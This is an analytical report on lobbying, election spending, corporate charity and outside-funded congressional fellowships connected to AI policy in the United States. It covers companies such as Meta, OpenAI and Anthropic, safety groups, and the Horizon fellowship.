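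Meta's lobbying spending has gone up and down since early 2025 without much of a trend. Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of that year and $5.8 million in the second (Axios, 2025). Its spending had risen to $6.5 million by the fourth quarter (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026). It reached $7.1 million in early 2026 and has been just under $6 million in each quarter since. Amazon's spending has stayed close to about $4.4 million a quarter.

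The companies that mainly sell AI models started with much lower lobbying spending, but it has grown much faster. OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.02 million a year later (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying (Washington Examiner, *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, 2026). It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and passed that figure in the first half of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI, spending $1.6 million to OpenAI's $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, a record quarter for both (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026).

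The table gives spending in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.36 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.10 | 3.57 |
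| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 in the first quarter | 1.2 |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, spent seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Nvidia's quarterly spending had reached $1.9 million by the third quarter of 2025, so the $1.25 million in the table was a drop from that level.

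The three smaller spenders, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, sharply increased their lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, though published totals differ. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report, put the total at nearly $6 million and reported record spending by each company.

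POGO's growth rate implies that the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to $4.42 million. The totals may differ because POGO added reports from the companies' outside lobbying firms to the companies' own reports. That would count some money twice, since a company's own total already includes what it pays outside firms. The lower figure seems safer for comparing companies, but either way the three spent considerably more than in the spring.

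Google's figure has a similar problem. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, put Alphabet's second-quarter lobbying at $5.3 million, well above the $3.57 million in the table. Several Google legal entities appear in lobbying filings, so Issue One may have included some that other counts left out. A reader who compares one outlet's figure for Google with another outlet's figure for Microsoft could easily be off by half.

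The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This figure excludes any lobbying by the firm's own staff, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, by Fortune's count, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Most of these companies also lobby on many issues besides AI, from taxes to satellite communications.

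### What safety groups report

Safety groups spend far less than AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, spent $2.81 million on lobbying between April 2024 and about the start of 2026, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. That is roughly $400,000 a quarter, while Meta spends $2.81 million about every six weeks.

Like the companies, ARI hires established Washington firms. It had paid $600,000 to one, $240,000 to a second and $140,000 to a third before it hired a fourth in January 2026.

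The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research charity, spends even less. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* gives $420,000 for 2025 but marks the figure as unverifiable. That total adds $310,000 of in-house lobbying to $110,000 for an outside firm. If the in-house report followed the usual rule and included the outside firm's fees, the true total would be $310,000.

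A major funder of safety groups also lobbies. Legis1 found two reports for the second quarter of 2026 that named Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which still uses Coefficient Giving's old name, and each showed $110,000 for the same lobbying firm. Neither report gave an area of interest. Coefficient Giving also funds global health work, so some or all of the money may have had nothing to do with AI.

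A small budget can still buy good access. Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026) records a group of seven lobbyists who raised "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" with Congress in the second quarter of 2026. Two were former members of the House of Representatives, and the other five had all worked for members of Congress, some for Republicans and some for Democrats. An official is much more likely to return a call from a former colleague than from a stranger warning of catastrophe, and hiring a former colleague costs a safety group the same as it costs an AI company.

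### What filings leave unclear

Cimino's *Lobbying Report* (2026), Anthropic's filing for the same quarter as Starr's, covers seven issue areas and lists seven lobbyists and twelve numbered bills. Four of those bills also appear in Starr's filing, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concern exports of advanced chips.

The forms don't show whether the two sets of lobbyists wanted the same thing. Anthropic, for instance, described its lobbying on the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which adds nothing to the bill's title. One part of Starr's filing is more informative. It lists funding for research on controlling AI and for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the lobbyists presumably supported.

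We also cannot tell how Anthropic divided its $1.97 million among the issues. It lobbied on AI safety standards, but also on defence procurement, energy, health care and the export controls that the Commerce Department had just imposed on its own models. A company in a dispute with the government would lobby more regardless of its views on AI risk. Treating all of Anthropic's lobbying as safety spending, or all of it as commercial, would therefore be a mistake.

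### What an "AI lobbying" total measures

These gaps matter much more when someone adds up thousands of filings. Bloomberg Government calculated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025. The fourth quarter accounted for $37.2 million, 38% more than a year earlier. These totals do not measure how much the AI industry spent to influence AI policy.

Bloomberg Government searched lobbying firms' reports for keywords including "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", but also "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". When a report matched, the whole fee went into the total, because firms don't have to divide their income by issue.

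Suppose a hospital chain pays a lobbying firm $100,000 a quarter to work on Medicare payments, drug prices, nurse shortages and AI diagnosis. If AI takes up a tenth of the firm's time, the chain spends about $10,000 on AI lobbying, but the total would include all $100,000. One lobbying executive told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now". If so, the total could keep growing even if nobody spent more on AI lobbying.

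The method also leaves out a lot of AI lobbying because it excludes the reports that organisations file for their own staff, which contain most of the spending in the table above. As a result, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which represents songwriters, ranks ahead of Anthropic. The Recording Industry Association of America ranks level with Nvidia at a little over $1 million, but Nvidia's own filings show $4.9 million for the year.

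The two music groups also want to restrict what AI companies can do with copyrighted work, so the $130 million includes spending by the industry's opponents and cannot be used to measure one side's influence.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports a different total for the same year, with top technology and AI companies spending more than $100 million. That total covers everything a few companies lobbied about, while Bloomberg Government's covers everyone who hired a firm to lobby about AI, among other things. Adding the two would count some money twice, and the difference between them is meaningless. Bloomberg Government's figure is a better indicator of growth because it was calculated the same way each year, but some of the rise must come from clients adding AI to lobbying they were already paying for.

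Some payments don't appear in any filing. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on its message, but the fees stay private because Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for it. This is legal if the firm only advises.

### Where a donor's name disappears

Election money has its own records, and how much they reveal depends on which kind of organisation the donor pays first.

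Suppose an investor gives $1 million to Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC. It reports the gift to the Federal Election Commission with the investor's name. When it then spends the money on an advertisement against a candidate, it reports that too, and the advertisement has to say who paid for it. A curious voter could get from the advertisement to the investor in a few minutes. (They couldn't prove that this investor's dollars bought this advertisement, since the money is pooled, but they would know who the donors were.)

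Now suppose a different investor gives $1 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules. Public First Action doesn't have to name the investor publicly. If it passes the money on to a super PAC, the super PAC must report Public First Action as the donor, which is accurate. A voter who looks up the advertisement will find Public First Action's name but not the investor's.

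The same thing would happen with a gift to Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. Even journalists can misidentify organisations as super PACs. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) wrongly calls Public First Action one. It also says the group had "kept most of its powder dry" by September, and mentions about $100,000 for an advertisement supporting Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat. Counting only the advertisements the group buys itself could make it seem barely involved in the elections, because that leaves out the money it gives to other committees.

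### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect members of Congress who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Public First Action planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties and began with advertisements for two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

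Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in late July. Together, the gifts are about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, so its lobbying reports leave out most of its political spending.

Anthropic's money can increase a group's election spending despite the company's reported ban on using it for elections, because the group can use it for other expenses and free up money from other donors. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million from other donors and needs $4 million for staff, research and advertisements about issues, leaving $6 million for elections. If a company gives it another $4 million on the condition that none of it goes to elections, the nonprofit can use the gift to pay those expenses and spend the full $10 million on elections without breaking its promise.

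The condition may also help with tax law, under which campaigning can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. If Public First Action had only the $24 million it passed to super PACs, it would appear to do nothing but campaign. With Anthropic's $40 million added, the transfers would be 37.5% of its money. None of this shows that Anthropic intended either effect, and a company could equally set such a condition because it doesn't want to help choose members of Congress.

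In April 2026 Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that gives directly to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily and can each give at most $5,000 a year. ARI also has a committee of this kind, ARI PAC (2026). Such committees must name anyone who gives more than $200 in a year, and their sums are tiny compared with those of the super PACs.

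The largest tally of industry donations is in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics. The group counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leading executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. The donors include OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

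The donors also include Anthropic, so the $180 million combines money from people who were trying to defeat each other's candidates. If all $40 million of Anthropic's gifts are in it, the other donors gave about $140 million. The tally is a fair measure of how much money the AI industry has put into politics, which is what Campaign Legal Center objects to, but a poor measure of how much went towards preventing regulation. It also stops in September, before the last weeks of the campaign.

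Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government. That is about twenty times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Technology executives have also given millions towards Trump's reconstruction of the White House's East Wing, which is neither lobbying nor election spending. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on state races in California, where the legislature has considered stricter AI rules than Congress has.

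### What the election money achieved

A Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan drew the most attention of any race. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's main AI safety bill. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, part of what Earle describes as a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future and others attacked him, and he lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

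The industry side also had disappointments in November. For example, the candidate AI super PACs had spent the most to support in the general election lost in South Carolina.

A super PAC's wins and losses don't show whether its money changed results, because it chooses whom to support. If it puts most of its money into close races, it will lose many of them even if the money helps. If it supports likely winners instead, perhaps so that they will remember it, it will have an excellent record without having changed any result. A swing between the parties also moves many seats at once for reasons unrelated to AI. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing similar races with and without the spending, and a single election offers too few of them.

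Spending can also influence legislators without changing who wins an election. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, even if Bores would have lost without it. Such fear would not show up in election results, and creating it could be worth a lot of money.

### Corporate charity as hidden influence

Disclosure laws are meant to make lobbying and election spending public. They mostly don't cover corporate giving to charity, another form of political influence, which the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues have studied.

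*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) examines grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. To test whether the grants followed political interests, it uses political changes that had little to do with a charity's needs. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell for a time. Grants to charities with personal links to politicians, such as a politician on the board, showed similar patterns. Gifts from the companies' political action committees, which are public, followed much the same patterns.

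The researchers estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is about two and a half times what corporate political action committees give in a year, and 35% of federal lobbying spending. The estimate depends on their model of how companies seek influence, and nobody can observe the motive behind a particular grant. But the timing of the grants is hard to explain if companies had only charitable motives.

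*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Bertrand and an overlapping group of colleagues, examined what the charities did afterwards. When a US agency proposes a regulation, anyone may send comments, and the agency discusses them when it publishes the final version. The researchers matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with records of corporate grants. They found that:

- soon after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company;
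- its comments resembled the company's more closely than those of other nonprofits did;
- the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments when nonprofits it had recently funded had commented too.

The last finding is the most worrying and the least certain. Agencies may have given companies' arguments extra weight because an apparently independent charity agreed with them. Or companies may do well on certain rules because their arguments are good, which would also attract nonprofits. The first two findings are harder to dismiss, although a company may give to a nonprofit because it already expects it to speak up.

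*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* doesn't apply well to Coefficient Giving and other philanthropic funders of AI safety. Its evidence is about gifts whose political purpose is hidden behind an unrelated cause, such as a hospital in a politically useful district. A foundation that funds an AI policy think tank may also want influence, but the grant is obviously connected to AI policy, so the foundation has no need to disguise its aim as support for something else.

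*Hall of Mirrors* is more relevant. An official will take similar advice from five nonprofits more seriously than advice from one. If the same foundation provides most of the money for all five, she should give their agreement somewhat less weight, but she can only do so if she knows about the funding. Lyon and Maxwell's model describes the same problem, with secret payments for lobbying instead of grants.

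How much she should discount their agreement depends on why the five agree. If the foundation told them what to write, she should count them as one opinion. If it sought out and funded people who had already reached the same conclusion on their own, their agreement is real, but she still hears from more of them than she would have without the foundation, and she may never hear from people it did not fund. Safety funders seem more likely to select people who already agree than to tell them what to write, since many of the people they fund were worried about AI before they received funding.

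Unlike a company that funds a charity's comments, a foundation usually doesn't expect to profit from the regulation, so it is less likely to promote a bad argument knowingly. But five groups with the same funder can still share a sincere mistake, so an official has just as much reason to know who the funder is. Nobody has applied the *Hall of Mirrors* analysis to AI safety funding, though the method would work. Researchers could compare the comments of groups that share a funder with those of similar groups that don't, before and after the grants.

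### Are safety groups outspent everywhere?

Some of the money in 2026 supports more AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants more regulation, and POGO itself notes that AI companies disagree about oversight.

Steinhauser has a point about federal lobbying. The seven companies in the table spent about $21 million in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 42 times the roughly $500,000 that ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund together spend in a typical quarter, going by their earlier filings. If Anthropic is counted on the safety side, the ratio falls to roughly 8 to 1.

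These ratios exaggerate the gap, since Amazon's lobbying on taxes and telehealth doesn't compete with ARI. Excluding Anthropic, the other six companies spent about $19 million, and they would match the two safety groups if they spent only 2.6% of that on the AI rules that safety groups care about. If other safety groups tripled the safety total to $1.5 million, the companies would still need to spend only about 8%. The real share is very probably higher for companies whose future depends on AI, so safety groups are almost certainly outspent on lobbying unless Anthropic counts as one of them. If all of Anthropic's lobbying is counted on the safety side, the other six companies would have to spend about 13% of their total on the same rules to match it, and it is much less clear which side spends more.

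The spending gap is much smaller in elections than in lobbying. Leading the Future's planned $125 million is about five times the $24 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs, and about twice the $64 million the group would have had in total if Anthropic's gifts came on top of its other money. These ratios are rough because they compare a plan with actual transfers. The smaller gap is recent, because most of the safety side's known money comes from one company that began giving in February 2026.

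This dependence both helps safety advocates and creates a problem for them. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat quoted by Earle, said of AI companies that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic could afford expensive testing requirements more easily than a new company could. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to slow its rivals might find cheaper ways to do it than spending $40 million and quarrelling with the government. Anthropic could easily be motivated by both safety and competitive advantage. A legislator who hears from a group that Anthropic funds therefore has a reason to ask what Anthropic stands to gain, just as she would with OpenAI and a children's coalition.

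It is therefore fairest to count Anthropic separately, as a company with commercial interests that also pays for safety advocacy. On that basis, independent safety groups spend far less than the industry on lobbying and somewhat less on elections. They probably don't spend less on policy fellows. Philanthropists sympathetic to AI safety have been prominent funders of fellowships, and that money appears in neither lobbying reports nor election filings.

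## Government fellows paid by outside funders

A policy fellow can spend a year or two writing memos and draft bills for a senator while a nonprofit pays the salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that started with money from Open Philanthropy, runs the best-known programme of this kind in AI policy. Politico investigated the programme in October 2023, and critics still accuse its funder of hidden influence.

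### Who selects, pays and supervises

Horizon chooses and pays the fellows, while the host decides what they work on. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). New fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks until each fellow and a host choose each other. Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. According to Horizon's notice for its 2026 fellows, the host supervises and directs all of their work.

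The host gets a specialist for free. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. By July 2026 the base salary was $130,000, and senior fellows got more than $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon didn't want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never work for a government salary.

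Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for fellows in Congress and federal agencies. If an outside-funded worker stays in the Senate for more than four weeks, the supervisor must tell the Senate ethics committee who pays the worker and how much. House guidance has long warned offices not to give fellows duties that benefit their sponsors, except by broadening the fellows' own knowledge.

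That guidance is easy to apply to a bank that lends an employee to the committee writing banking law, but much harder to apply to a foundation, which may badly want a law to pass even though it would make no money from it.

### Why offices say yes

Congress is short of people who understand technology. Its committees have just over half as many staff as they did at their peak in the early 1990s (Lenhart 2026, *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*). In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house research body. Many people want to rebuild it, including Max Moran (2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*), and members of both parties have introduced another bill to do so (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*).

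When nobody in a congressional office understands a bill, its staff will ask someone outside. About ten years before the Politico story, a congressional aide named Travis Moore had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he turned to a big technology company, and doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, another fellowship programme.

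The shortage was still severe in October 2026. Irwin (2026) found in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such staffer. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that two other representatives had released a draft AI law almost 270 pages long four months earlier.

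Fellowships are a poor long-term fix because most fellows leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third managed to. Zwetsloot has said he hopes that programmes like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. For now, the realistic alternative to an outside-funded expert is often an overworked generalist who asks a lobbyist for help.

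### What Politico found

Bordelon found Horizon fellows in the offices with the most influence over AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees, and at think tanks including RAND.

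Open Philanthropy paid for the first group of fellows before Horizon was a separate organisation. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the sum as $2,869,940, awarded in January 2022. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main donors.

The funder had close ties to two companies that Congress was thinking of regulating. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. A year earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for the fellowship when it began in 2021, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president,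 Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. He also said they should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their funder could gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

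Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the foundation had not been actively involved in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees.

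The evidence for a financial motive is fairly weak. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and the $30 million to OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. These points don't address Karnofsky, whose wife presumably did have a large stake in Anthropic, but his marriage alone is weak evidence that the whole fellowship was an industry scheme.

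Critics also argued that the policies Open Philanthropy's network favoured would help the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench them. Levine answered that the burden would fall on companies with vast resources, not on smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems. Who is right depends on which models a law covers. A start-up that built only small models would be exempt, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would need the same licence and have less money to get it.

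The two companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition makes it less likely that licensing was a plan to enrich both companies.

Stretton's other point still holds, because a funder can have a policy interest without a financial one. Open Philanthropy clearly wanted policymakers in Washington to take catastrophic risks more seriously. But a rule against fellows working on anything their funder cares about would also stop a cancer charity's fellow from working on cancer, and offices would lose most of the expertise they take on fellows for.

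A funder can also influence an office without giving anyone instructions. Suppose one aide in a senator's office covers AI, health care and farming, and a foundation then pays for a full-time expert on engineered viruses. The office can now produce a good bill on engineered viruses, but still not one on hiring software that discriminates against older applicants. Raji's main worry was similar. She feared that attention to existential dangers would crowd out bias, misinformation and privacy. A promise not to direct fellows' work doesn't address that concern.

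### The licensing proposal from RAND

The same Politico investigation described an email from Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND. On 19 April 2023 he sent a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

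RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. In September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. RAND's spokesman said RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic. The spokesman also said Alstott had asked for privacy because the document "was not yet final".

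That is a normal reason not to publish a draft, but it is less convincing once 40 congressional staffers, the people who could turn the draft into law, have it. A draft ready to influence them was arguably also ready for criticism from people who disagreed with it, who could hardly object to a text they had never seen.

However, RAND's leaders were open about what they wanted. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, and Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September about existential risks from AI. The public could therefore learn their position, but not that a specific text was already circulating in Congress or who had written it.

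### How much was hidden?

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the Politico story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to fund foreign policy experts in Congress.

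Much of what Politico reported was already public. When Open Philanthropy launched the fellowship in 2021, it announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In a question session at the time, Open Philanthropy contrasted this criterion with how other fellowships chose people. When it recruited the second group, it again asked for alignment, this time with its priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" (Open Philanthropy, 2022).

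Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, which is still online, lists "drafting legislation" among the duties of congressional fellows. Bordelon learned from Horizon's website that Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI. A covert operation would not normally publish its funder, selection criteria and staff's previous employers.

Other facts were harder to find. The 2022 post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, which few Senate aides read, and it left out the placements that would have interested them most. It named ten organisations that had taken fellows from the first group. An undated Open Philanthropy grant page lists all fifteen fellows at twelve hosts. The two hosts missing from the post, Heinrich's office and a Senate Commerce subcommittee, are the only two in Congress. The post did not describe its list as complete, and congressional offices may have asked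 not to appear in a recruitment advertisement. Still, a reader of the post would not have learned that Open Philanthropy was paying for staff in the Senate.

The programme's name also became less informative. Its first fellows were called "Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellows", which identified the funder, while later ones were called "Horizon fellows". Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan had always been to set up an independent organisation with several funders. He said he ran the project independently, but Open Philanthropy incubated it because he had no nonprofit of his own at first. That is a good reason for the change, though the new name still had the effect that worried Skaggs.

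Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer said this. Both organisations told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks.

The denial may have been true of Horizon's recruitment by then. But the second group applied by September 2022, under the published criterion, and started work in 2023, so some of its fellows were probably in Senate offices when Politico called. A person can care about AI and biosecurity without expecting a catastrophe, and the 2022 document said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Still, an applicant who thought catastrophic risks were science fiction would probably have struggled to show "sufficient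 alignment".

Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, because the figure was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his licensing plan.

The later funding and RAND's draft can therefore fairly be called "hidden", but "covert" is a bad description of the fellowship as a whole. The host offices obviously knew that someone else was paying the salary, but Politico's story leaves open whether they knew who funded Horizon. If they knew about Open Philanthropy, they could allow for its views when reading a fellow's memo, as an official does with a lobbyist. If they didn't, Skaggs had a strong case, regardless of what a recruitment post on a forum had said.

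### Fellows paid for by technology companies

Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a similar programme partly funded by industry. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has placed fellows in government for 50 years, had added six fellows for AI. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding. The fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and to five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

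The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive as well as OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023 and then wrote to friends, many of whom ran AI companies, about funding it. The fellows were in place by October. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. Horizon had given a similar assurance about Open Philanthropy.

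Stretton objected to this programme too, comparing it to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. His objection is stronger here because the companies would directly gain or lose money from the laws these offices were writing. Their 35% share means no single company could have closed the programme by leaving, but AAAS might still hesitate to upset five donors it hoped to ask again.

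TechCongress went further to avoid conflicts. It started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations and relied on philanthropies such as the Ford and Knight Foundations. It also looked for people with a general interest in technology policy, and Moore called it a "red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. This approach makes it harder for a funder with one cause to fill an office with people who share it, but it presumably also excludes some of the people who know most about AI.

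The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation was the most open about its sponsors. It described one of its two technology fellows as "presented by" Google and the other as "presented by" Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, said this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. He objected even though the sponsors were public. Disclosure helps an official discount a lobbyist's advice, but it works less well for a fellow, who is a colleague and whose memos don't name the sponsor.

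These programmes are also financially linked. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows that Horizon has given $150,000 to AAAS, $240,000 to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has funded technology staff at the White House and federal agencies. Zwetsloot said the AAAS money came from "leftover general funds" and was meant to help launch its AI programme. A senator with one fellow from Horizon and another from AAAS might reasonably consider them independent sources of advice, without knowing that Horizon had helped pay for both.

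### Horizon since 2023

Horizon has grown a lot. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, puts its community at more than 85 fellows and alumni. It had $20 million in assets in 2024 and spent about $5.2 million that year, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon now also supports people at an earlier stage. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 per participant for people trying to enter AI policy.

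Tax filings now provide a partial answer to the question Zwetsloot didn't answer in 2023. Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or about 39%, all in 2023. Without the roughly $11.5 million listed for 2024, the total is $18.6 million, and Good Ventures' share is 63%. Horizon therefore still got most of its money from its original backers around the time of the Politico story, though it has since become less dependent on them.

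The newer money is harder to trace. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, in which a donor puts money into an account, gets a tax deduction, and later recommends a grant. The fund reports the grant on its tax return as its own, without naming the donor. The stated purpose of the $7.5 million grant is "HEALTH". The returns don't show whether the money came from one donor or several, or what views on AI regulation they hold, if any.

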